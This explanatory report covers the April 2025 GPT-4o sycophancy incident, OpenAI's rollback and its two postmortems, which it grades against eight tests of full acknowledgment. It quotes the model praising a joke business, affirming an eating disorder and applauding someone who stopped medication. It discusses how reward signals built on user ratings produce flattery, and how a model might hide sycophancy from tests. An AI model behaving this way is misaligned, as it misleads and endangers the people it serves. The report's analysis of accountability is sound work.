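# OpenAI's response to the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy failure as an example of full acknowledgment

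## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed foolish or dangerous plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the problem that weekend. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by the night of 29 April, and it published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

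### The product and the fault

ChatGPT is a website and app, launched in November 2022, where people type messages and a large language model generates replies. The model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times without renaming the product. GPT-4o (the "o" is for "omni", since it handles images and sound as well as text) was released in May 2024, and a year later it was the default model. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two posts on the incident.

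GPT-4o was the name for a series of models. By early May 2025, OpenAI counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launch. The GPT-4o that a user talked to in April could therefore behave quite differently from the one they were used to from the winter.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by finding something kind to say about a user's first short story. It would be sycophantic to tell the user to quit their job because the story is a masterpiece. Users called this behavior "glazing". OpenAI had already written in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, that they should avoid sycophancy. Fortune pointed out the conflict between GPT-4o's behavior and the Model Spec while the episode was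 still going on.

### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

A chat model is first pre-trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it how to behave with users. It learns that in post-training, and each GPT-4o update involved a new round of post-training. OpenAI describes the process most plainly in its second post on the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

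The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers collect a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate them. The next step is reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, a scoring system gives each response a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

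Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak essay, and the model produces one frank answer and one gushing answer. If the gushing answer scores higher, and this happens across many such prompts, the model gradually learns to gush, even if nobody instructs it to flatter. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users, and the balance among them shapes how the model behaves.

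All of this changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. A system prompt is a block of written instructions about what tone to take and what to avoid, which the company places ahead of the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. OpenAI can rewrite it without retraining the model. Interconnects, a newsletter on how AI models are made, noted that the April update changed both the weights and the system prompt.

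Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also runs safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. Its internal experts spend time talking to the model, a spot check that the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test can't by itself show whether the version people prefer gives truthful answers.

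### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI A/B tested a handful of them with real users, and the version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI launched HH as the April update, although some in-house testers had said that it felt slightly off.

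The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date most accounts give for the update. Altman announced it on X that Friday, saying that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company's formal notice, a modest entry in its *Model Release Notes* dated 25 April, lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, meant to make it more proactive. OpenAI ends the entry by saying it hopes users will agree that the model feels more intuitive.

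Altman conceded part of the problem almost at once. In an article dated Saturday 26 April, The Decoder (2025) reported that he had said the model "glazes too much" and promised a fix. Complaints still piled up over the weekend, mostly as screenshots on X and Reddit. One widely shared post of 27 April, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), called GPT-4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone". Some of the critics were prominent in the tech industry. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about three days during the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, said that tuning models to please people was dangerous. Clement Delangue, head of the AI code-sharing company Hugging Face, shared a Reddit post that accused OpenAI of psychological manipulation.

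OpenAI spent those two days watching early usage and user feedback, and later said it was clear by Sunday the 27th that the model was falling short. Late that night Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that parts of it were very good. He wrote that fixes would come that day and that week, and that OpenAI would share what it had learned "at some point". VentureBeat (2025) printed the post in full the next day. The plural "updates" matters to the question of which version OpenAI went back to.

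The first fix, a change to the system prompt, went out the same night. We know roughly what changed because a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) extracted the prompt before and after. The programmer Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one replaced these with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" and an instruction to combine warmth with honesty.

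The sycophancy came from the retrained model, which OpenAI later attributed to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For a few days, however, it was reasonable to blame the system prompt's line about vibes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, encouraged that theory on the Monday when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Willison adopted the theory on 30 April because no one had denied it. He later added a correction to his comparison, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause, that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the new wording was a temporary workaround.

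That also explains why a patch couldn't fully fix the problem. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said in a Reddit Q&A shortly after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt a tool for steering something as delicate as how to disagree gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the model itself. The ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco offices to work out what had happened, while engineers restored the earlier version in stages. OpenAI said this took around 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday afternoon Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. By late Tuesday everyone was on the older version.

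OpenAI published its first post that night, a short statement that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It published a second, much longer post on Friday 2 May, a week after the rollout was complete.

### What the model actually wrote

In the best-known and mildest example, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". A Reddit user went further and pitched a business selling, literally, "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply at length. ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant", compared it to performance art and admired the planned product names. According to the Reddit user, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

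One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT responded with affirmations that praised the "clean burn of hunger". Bloomberg reported the exchange, and DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, repeated it in its article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The operator of an X account that posts criticism of AI posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied "good for you" and said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A sensible reply would have treated the message as a sign of possible psychosis and steered the person towards help.

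All four prompts were insincere. The cereal cafe prompt was mockery, and VentureBeat described the stick business as a gag and said the author of the medication message was pretending. So nobody in these exchanges was about to starve or put their savings into the stick business.

Staging a prompt hardly weakens it as evidence that the model behaved this way. ChatGPT could not reliably tell a tester from a person who meant every word, and someone who really had stopped their medication could have typed the same message and got a similar answer. But staged prompts are weak evidence of how often ordinary users got such replies, because people post the most startling screenshots they can produce.

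Some reports came from unstaged use. One Reddit user wrote that a friend with relationship troubles had found ChatGPT's advice fairly good in the past, but that it was now telling the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. A user on X relayed a complaint from a sister with no technical background, who had noticed the constant validation and was having trouble trusting the chatbot. These secondhand anecdotes come without transcripts, but they suggest that people ran into the fault without looking for it, which fits with OpenAI seeing enough in its own usage data and feedback by Sunday to act. The claim that ChatGPT had given an "open endorsement" of terrorism deserves more caution, because it rests on one user's description of their own screenshots.

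### Which version did OpenAI restore?

Neither of OpenAI's posts names the model that replaced the faulty one. The first calls it "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", and the second "the previous GPT‑4o version". Outside accounts conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March 2025, known inside the company as GG. DeepLearning.AI reports that OpenAI went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot (a fixed, dated copy of the model) from November 2024.

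The evidence that OpenAI returned to the late-March version is much stronger than the evidence that it returned to the November one. In its release notes for 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o". The same log lists GPT-4o model updates on 20 November 2024, 29 January 2025, 27 March 2025 and 25 April 2025, so reverting the most recent one would restore the 27 March version. Returning to the November version would have meant undoing three updates, including the January one, which had moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. The model would have lost those seven months of knowledge, and the log doesn't mention such a loss.

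According to the Times, OpenAI also didn't want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding by rolling back further. DeepLearning.AI gives no source for its claim. This is a guess, but the mistake may have arisen because OpenAI had offered the March version to outside developers only under a rolling label, "chatgpt-4o-latest", and had promised a dated copy for later. Anyone looking for the last dated snapshot before April would have found November's.

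No OpenAI document names the March version as the one it restored, so the identification rests on the order of the log and on the Times's reporting, which agree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman complained about on 27 April. OpenAI therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that its chief executive had just called too sycophantic, though it may well have been more balanced than HH.

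## What would count as full acknowledgment of a model's misbehavior?

By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had restored an older version of GPT-4o, admitted that the newer one flattered users, and offered an explanation. Many companies do less when their software misbehaves. But calling a response "full" is only meaningful if we know what a full response would contain and how often companies come close to giving one.

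### Four kinds of response

Suppose a company sells a math tutor built on a language model, and a newspaper reports that the tutor has been telling children their wrong answers are right. The company could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the developer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Full acknowledgment | Confirms the behavior, accepts responsibility, explains the cause and the failure of oversight, corrects the fault and makes promises that outsiders can check | "Our tutor praised wrong answers because we trained it on children's ratings and never tested for this; our product committee approved it, we have restored the old version, and we will publish an error rate with every update." |
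| Partial acknowledgment | Confirms the behavior but omits the cause, the responsibility or the correction | "The tutor accepted some wrong answers last week, and it no longer does." |
| Reframing | Accepts that the output occurred but says it means something else | "The children in the article kept arguing until the tutor gave in." |
| Rebuttal | Denies the behavior or rejects the evidence for it | "Our tutor does not do this, and we believe the screenshots are fake." |

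These labels describe what a company says, whether or not it is right. If the screenshots are fake, a rebuttal is the correct response. A company can also change its response. AT&T first tried to blame others for a failure of its long-distance service in New York, but later accepted responsibility and apologized.

### Where the tests come from

The eight tests below are a working tool that no standards body has endorsed. They combine ideas from four sources, only one of which concerns AI.

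The AT&T case comes from image repair theory, which the communication scholar William Benoit developed to classify what people and companies say when accused of wrongdoing. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) starts from the observation that an accusation has two parts, that the accused did something and that it was bad. The accused can deny the act or say that somebody else did it. They can evade responsibility by pleading provocation, ignorance, accident or good intentions. They can try to make the act look less offensive, for instance by playing down the damage, stressing their good record or attacking the accuser. They can promise to repair the damage or prevent a repeat, which Benoit calls corrective action. They can also confess and ask for forgiveness, which he calls mortification.

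Denial corresponds roughly to rebuttal, and most of the evasions and minimizations are forms of reframing. Benoit counts shifting the blame as a kind of denial, but this report counts it as reframing, because a developer that blames a user or a supplier usually concedes that the output occurred.

The bigger difficulty is that Benoit is writing about persuasion. He says that perceptions matter more than reality, because a company's image suffers whenever its audience believes it guilty. He still advises a company at fault to admit it immediately, partly because that is morally right and partly because a false denial does more damage once the truth emerges, though he concedes that a confession may invite lawsuits. But candor may not be the best way to repair an image. *Prescribing versus describing* reports an experiment that compared Benoit's five strategies in a single product-harm crisis,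 and making the event seem less offensive helped the company's reputation more than apology or corrective action did. *No Excuses*, a study that randomly assigned 534 people among 14 image repair strategies, argues for mortification and corrective action instead. Whichever is right, a company can plausibly win back its public without telling anyone what happened. The tests therefore use Benoit's categories but not his measure of success.

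Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory has a similar limit, but it usefully ranks a company's priorities. Coombs (2013) says the company should first tell people how to protect themselves, then help them cope by expressing sympathy and explaining the corrective action. Only then should it address its reputation, with responses that range from denying the crisis, through diminishing it, to rebuilding trust with apologies and compensation. Each step concedes more and costs the company more. Coombs recommends conceding only as much as the threat requires, and the threat grows if the company has a history of similar crises. On his theory, a full apology for an accident protects a company's reputation no better than an excuse accompanied by the safety and coping information, so a company could follow his advice and stop well short of full acknowledgment.

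Software engineers have a tradition, the postmortem, that is much less concerned with appearances. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes and the actions needed to prevent a repeat. Google wants postmortems to be "blameless", an idea it traces to healthcare and avionics. The writers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for the faults in the system that left people with bad information.

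A chapter of the same title in Google's later workbook illustrates this with an accident. While Google was retiring a rack of servers, an engineer retried a step that had already run. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, and a bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter", so it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The chapter compares a bad postmortem of the accident with a good one. The bad one came out four months late, gave no figure for the impact except its duration, named culprits and proposed to "make humans less error-prone". The good one appeared within a week, linked its conclusions to the data and gave each follow-up action an owner and a verifiable end state. Google credits those actions with making a similar accident three years later much smaller.

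The only source written for AI is *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*, a short definition from the AI Incident Database. The database is a public collection of reported AI failures, and its editors want the companies involved to add their side. They define a response as an official public statement from whoever allegedly built or deployed the system. It typically covers what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do to remedy the incident and prevent others.

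One of the editors' examples is a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping center in 2016. The manufacturer, Knightscope, apologized and gave its version of events, adding that its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident, which Benoit would call bolstering. The editors accept this as a response but note that it contains little about prevention. They make the same criticism of their other example, a Facebook statement on fake accounts.

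### The eight tests

1. The developer confirms the behavior, specifically enough that a user who had seen it would recognize it. This is the database's "what happened" and the opposite of Benoit's simple denial.

2. The developer accepts responsibility. The test comes from Benoit's mortification and from the most accommodating end of Coombs's scale. "We are sorry that some families were disappointed" fails it, because the company regrets the families' feelings and says nothing about its own conduct.

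3. The developer explains the technical cause. Both the database and Google require this, and Google's reviewers also check whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep". "A problem in training" gives a location and no cause.

4. The developer explains why its checks failed and who decided to release the model. The first half comes from the postmortem tradition, with its search for gaps in the system. The second half partly conflicts with that tradition.

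5. The developer corrects the fault. This is the first half of Benoit's corrective action, restoring the situation that existed before. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list what a developer can do about a dangerous model that people are already using: block particular users, limit how much the model produces, disable features, forbid certain uses or shut it down. They had catastrophic risks in mind, but the same measures suit milder faults.

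6. The developer makes promises that outsiders can check. Benoit and the database both want a commitment to prevention, and Google supplies the standard for judging one. Google criticizes action items that begin with "Improve" or "Make better", since nobody can say when they are complete, and prefers ones like adding an alert that goes off when a set percentage of machines disappears.

7. The developer states whom the fault harmed and how many people it reached. Google wants numbers on impact, and says a well-informed estimate beats no data. Coombs's priorities point the same way, as does a review of crisis research from the Institute for Public Relations, which lists a focus on victims among the practices with consistent evidence behind them.

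8. The developer lets outsiders verify the account, by publishing the underlying data or giving an independent party access to it. This extends Google's habit of linking conclusions to their sources. Benoit supplies a reason for it in the Exxon Valdez oil spill: Exxon called its cleanup swift and competent, and newspapers were able to show that it was neither.

The first six tests spell out the definition of full acknowledgment in the table. The last two go beyond that definition, because a company could pass the first six with an account that never mentions a victim and that nobody else can confirm. Adding up the passes would give a misleading score, because a developer can partly meet a test and some failures matter far more than others. For example, a developer that denies the behavior has not acknowledged it, however detailed the rest of its statement is.

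A full acknowledgment should say at what level of the company a release was approved, which a developer can do without naming anyone. Google avoids blaming individuals and teams because people who fear public shaming hide the facts that would prevent the next accident. That makes sense inside a company, where managers can usually find out who approved what. But outsiders reading "our tests looked good" can't tell whether a junior engineer missed a warning or the executives saw it and went ahead, and these call for different remedies. If the tutoring company wrote that its product committee had seen two teachers' complaints and approved the update anyway because children were using the tutor more, readers would know at what level the decision was made and why.

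A full acknowledgment should also treat exposure and harm separately. A developer that runs its own chatbot should be able to count who used a given version on a given day. Harm is much harder to count, since someone who took bad advice may never report it or even connect it with the chatbot. It's reasonable to expect the company to give a figure for exposure and an honest description of what harm it looked for and found. Coombs's first priority applies here too. If a chatbot has praised people for stopping their medication, the most useful thing its developer can publish is a warning not to act on what the chatbot said.

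Whether outsiders can check a developer's explanation depends on which part of the system it concerns. Simon Willison could compare GPT-4o's old and new system prompts because someone had extracted both. Outsiders can't extract a reward signal in a similar way, so they can check an explanation based on one only if the developer shares evidence.

### How often do companies admit a failure?

Two studies from 2025 offer base rates, though neither measured full acknowledgment directly.

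In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied responses to incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They read a sample of 200 incidents closely and sorted the responses into ten categories. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, apply the categories to all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024, using the incident summaries and linked news articles. The responsible party made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. Some form of remedy followed in 15%, some kind of reform in 28%, and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4%.

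"Statement" covers denials and justifications as well as apologies. Air Canada acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update it. Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, released the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Each counts as one statement. The share of incidents in which anyone admitted anything must therefore be lower than 51%, but Xiao and colleagues don't say how the 541 statements divide, so we don't know how much lower.

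The other categories are broad too. Remedy includes fines and criminal charges, nearly all of which came from regulators and courts. Compensation appears in only 6% of incidents. Reform includes new laws. The closest match to the test on correcting the fault is a change to the system's design, which someone, almost always the company behind the system, made in 11% of incidents. Companies investigated themselves in about 7%.

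Using GPT-4 Turbo to label the incidents adds some uncertainty. Researchers checked its labels on 200 incidents, 20 for each category, and agreed with 87% of them. For statements, it was right in 17 of 20 cases, which is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Counts for rare categories are even less certain. If the model wrongly labeled one incident in 25 as a withdrawal, it would produce about 40 false withdrawals, and it found only 47 in total.

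Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports when they downloaded it in March 2025. The database's editors had been tagging official responses since 2023. The tag appeared on 163 reports covering 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents.

Richards and colleagues then read the tagged reports and concluded that only five met the database's own definition. (The paper once gives this as five out of 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Some contained remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from a company, which often blamed a user or a third party. When researchers found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson reframed the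 problem in the usual way, replying that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

The 5% is a poor estimate of how often companies respond. It misses some responses because editors can only tag what people submit, and they started late. It also includes responses that shouldn't count, because in 29% of the incidents with a tagged response, nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, so there was no company to respond. The gap between 5% and 51% mostly reflects what each study counted. Xiao and colleagues count a spokesperson's quote in a news story as a response, while the other database counts a response only if an editor notices and labels a report.

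Both collections rely on the media, which favor surprising and controversial cases and miss problems that companies fix quietly. They also mix chatbots with car crashes, police facial recognition and deepfake scams, whose perpetrators would not be expected to publish a postmortem. Neither sample can therefore show how chatbot developers usually behave. Both end before April 2025, so neither includes the GPT-4o failure.

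Richards and colleagues found five official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Google's statement after its Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In each case the company had little room for denial and said it intended to learn and improve, but none explained publicly what it had learned or what it would do differently. By comparison, OpenAI was unusual in describing its reward signals and release tests at length on 2 May.

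## What did OpenAI admit in its two postmortems?

OpenAI admitted much more in its 2 May post than in its 29 April post. The April post is short, and roughly half of it covers planned features and methods. The May post is more than three times as long and contains nearly everything that earned OpenAI its reputation for candor.

### The post of 29 April

In the first post, OpenAI confirms that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and gives one reason. While adjusting the model's personality, the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI gives no example, but a student told that an essay is brilliant might click thumbs-up immediately and learn that the praise was worthless only when the grade arrives two weeks later. The feedback data would then include the thumbs-up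 but not the student's later disappointment.

The company accepts blame in a single sentence: "We fell short and are working on getting it right." It doesn't say which tests it had run, whether anyone had noticed a problem, or why it had released the model.

Two passages deserve some suspicion. In the first, OpenAI writes that with so many people using ChatGPT, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promises a choice of personalities. This comes close to reframing, because it treats sycophancy as a matter of taste. Someone who really had stopped their medication because of radio signals in the walls would need a different answer, whatever personality they preferred. In the second, OpenAI promises to keep expanding its evaluations to find "issues beyond sycophancy". A reader could easily conclude that the existing evaluations already covered sycophancy, but three days later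 OpenAI admitted that its release process had no such evaluation.

OpenAI's description of the harm is also odd. It says that sycophantic interactions can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", but flattery is dangerous largely because people enjoy it. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalls ChatGPT calling her ideas for an outline "a game-changer". She liked the compliments until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

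### How the update got through review

OpenAI opens the second post with a better description of the fault. The model had tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", which the company says raises safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. OpenAI then describes the checks it runs on new models before release, in enough detail to show where they failed to catch the fault in the April update.

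Offline evaluations come first on the list. They cover personality as well as ability, and OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model. The April update generally did well, even on the tests of behavior, which is less surprising given that none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well also do spot checks, which OpenAI says involve "judgment and taste".

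The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help breaking into a bank's computers. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some evaluations for hallucination (stating made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserves two further checks mainly for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The first is a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create bioweapons. The second is red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say whether the April update went through either check. It probably didn't, because OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but this is a guess.

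Sycophancy fitted badly into all of this because the damage comes from the model's answer. The user usually means no harm, and the question is often an innocent one that nobody needs to block, such as "Is my plan a good one?"

The last step was the A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

### The costly admissions

OpenAI admits that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although it had told its models to avoid it. It also admits that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that research on mirroring and emotional reliance was under way but had not yet reached the release process.

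OpenAI also admitted that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. It said its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. These comments were much weaker than a warning that the model endorsed dangerous plans, a distinction that retellings tend to omit.

OpenAI then says it had to choose between holding the update back because of the testers' unease and trusting the good scores and the A/B test. It launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it now says that "this was the wrong call". This is the most damaging admission in the two posts. It shows that OpenAI had a reason for doubt and went ahead anyway, whereas readers told only about the missing test would have assumed the company couldn't see the problem. Benoit warned that a confession may invite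 lawsuits, and this one would be useful to a lawyer suing the company.

OpenAI also writes that interpreting user feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility". Users had liked the flattering model, so the company could have made the obvious excuse that it gave people what they asked for.

The company also admits to poor communication, saying it "didn't proactively announce" the update and that its release notes gave too little detail. The first claim isn't quite right, because Altman had announced the update on X. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) relayed claims of better "vibes", formatting and intuition for what users need. OpenAI gave no benchmark scores because such gains were harder to quantify.

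The criticism of the release notes is fair. OpenAI does not mention the new reward signal in the entry for 25 April, and BGR, a technology news site, complained at the time about the lack of detail. The problem predates April 2025. An entry from August 2024 opens with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and OpenAI then explains that it is still researching how to measure and communicate changes in a model's behavior.

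One of the lessons at the end of the second post is partly an excuse. OpenAI writes that people now use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago" and had not made a primary focus. Benoit would classify this as a claim of ignorance. Such use may well have grown quickly, but OpenAI was already testing answers about suicide and studying emotional reliance, so it can't have been wholly unaware.

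The two posts describe OpenAI's use of user ratings differently. In the first, OpenAI presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training its models. In the second, it says that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on that feedback. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose example answers, but it never explains the difference. This discrepancy doesn't settle whether the new signal caused the sycophancy.

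### The six promises

OpenAI lists six changes to its process in the second post. In plain words, they are:

1. It will explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults can now stop a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.
2. In some cases, it plans to let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback, in what it calls an "alpha" phase.
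3. It will give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
4. It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
5. It will get better at measuring whether its models follow the Model Spec.
6. It will announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, however subtle, and explain their known limitations.

Outside its list of six commitments, OpenAI also says in its explanation of what went wrong that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process. This is more concrete than several of the six. Google's reviewers would probably send back the third, fourth and fifth, since nobody could say when OpenAI had finished valuing spot checks more or improving its evaluations. None of the six has a deadline or a named team. The first has the firmest wording ("we commit to blocking launches"), but outsiders rarely hear about launches a company blocks. The sixth is the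 easiest to check, because anyone can compare the release notes with what the company ships.

### How the posts score

The table applies the eight tests to the text of each post, leaving aside whether OpenAI's account is true.

| Test | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the behavior | Partly: flattery and agreement only | Met: adds anger, impulsive acts and negative emotions |
| Accepts responsibility | Met: "We fell short" | Met: "the wrong call" |
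| Explains the technical cause | Partly: "short-term feedback", with no mechanism | Met, provisionally: a new reward signal and other changes weakened the main one |
| Explains why checks failed and who decided | Not met | Partly: the checks in detail, the deciders only as "we" |
| Corrects the fault | Met: update withdrawn | Met: update withdrawn |
| Makes promises outsiders can check | Partly: a choice of personalities | Partly: announcements that include limitations |
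| States whom the fault harmed and how many it reached | Not met | Not met: kinds of risk only |
| Lets outsiders verify the account | Not met | Not met |

OpenAI passes the responsibility test because the test is whether a company owns its conduct, and "this was the wrong call" does that more clearly than most apologies would. Neither post contains an apology, or even the words "sorry" or "apologize." The invented tutoring company, by contrast, said it was sorry some families were disappointed but didn't own its conduct. Someone who had taken bad advice from the model might still have liked an apology from OpenAI.

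The postmortems fail the last two tests because they leave out evidence. OpenAI says its evaluations "generally looked good" but gives no scores. It says a small number of users liked the model, but not how many or by what margin. It includes no examples of the model's responses, so readers who missed the screenshots would learn that the model had fueled anger but not what it had written. Privacy is a good reason not to publish real conversations, but OpenAI could have published the withdrawn model's responses to its own prompts.

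OpenAI also does not estimate how many people used the updated model between Thursday and Tuesday, though it ran the service and should have been able to. The only large number it gives is 500 million weekly users, which it cites in the first post to argue for more personalities.

OpenAI did not tell users in either post to distrust the sycophantic answers they had received, though Coombs's ranking says such a warning should come first. In July, four former US government technologists asked in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) how OpenAI had informed users that the answers they had received raised safety concerns. They also asked what results a model needed before release and how the April update had compared with earlier models.

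### How people reacted

Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had put anything about the bug on its news site. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, called the explanation "paper thin". The second post got a much better reception. Willison (2025) was delighted with it and compared it to "a good outage postmortem". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thought OpenAI had handled the response very well, and expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading lab decides to release a model. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and had recently criticized it, wrote that he was glad the company was sharing more.

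Willison's comparison holds for speed and narrative, because the long post came out quickly and, like Google's example postmortem, explains how steps that looked sensible led to a bad result. The comparison is weaker on evidence and follow-up, because Google wants data behind the conclusions and an owner for each action. Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, recommended OpenAI's explanation while correctly noting that "many concrete details are lacking".

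Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, commented most pointedly on the missing sycophancy test. After the second post, he was glad the company had "said it plainly: they ran no evals for sycophancy". OpenAI made the slightly narrower statement that it had no such evaluations in deployment, so its researchers may have measured sycophancy elsewhere. Adler hoped the company would now have a test for every goal in the Model Spec. In its fifth promise, OpenAI says that its goals "need to be backed by strong evals", but it doesn't promise one for each goal.

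Adler also doubted that a test would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he asked what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. He had already warned Goldman that a company trying to train sycophancy away might only teach the model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". If he is right, a model could pass a test built from blatant cases and still be sycophantic in subtler ones. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI offers little on this point. In the first post it promises to refine "core training techniques", without saying which. Its six promises in the second post cover testing, approval and communication, but not how it trains models.

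That gap also leaves a complaint about user ratings unanswered. Lowe thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Mowshowitz looked for a promise to stop using such ratings as a reward, but neither post contains one. OpenAI defends the signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In the first post, it says it is revising how it uses feedback to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. This might help the student with the bad grade, but a chatbot can also keep someone satisfied for years by agreeing with them.

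Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the disclosure but thought the lessons it drew were too narrow. In his view, the company tests for specific faults it already has in mind and would now add sycophancy to the list, when it should be looking for whatever might go wrong next. OpenAI partly addresses this in the text, where it names hallucination, deception and reliability alongside personality as grounds for blocking a launch and concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

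He also wanted the testers to have a veto, so that anyone who wished to launch over their objections would have to persuade them first. He recognized that the first promise gives them something like a veto. But the wording is ambiguous. OpenAI commits to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, but in the same item it writes of "weighing" those signals against the quantitative ones. It doesn't say who does the weighing, so a manager who trusted the A/B test could decide that its results outweighed the testers' objections and release another model like HH.

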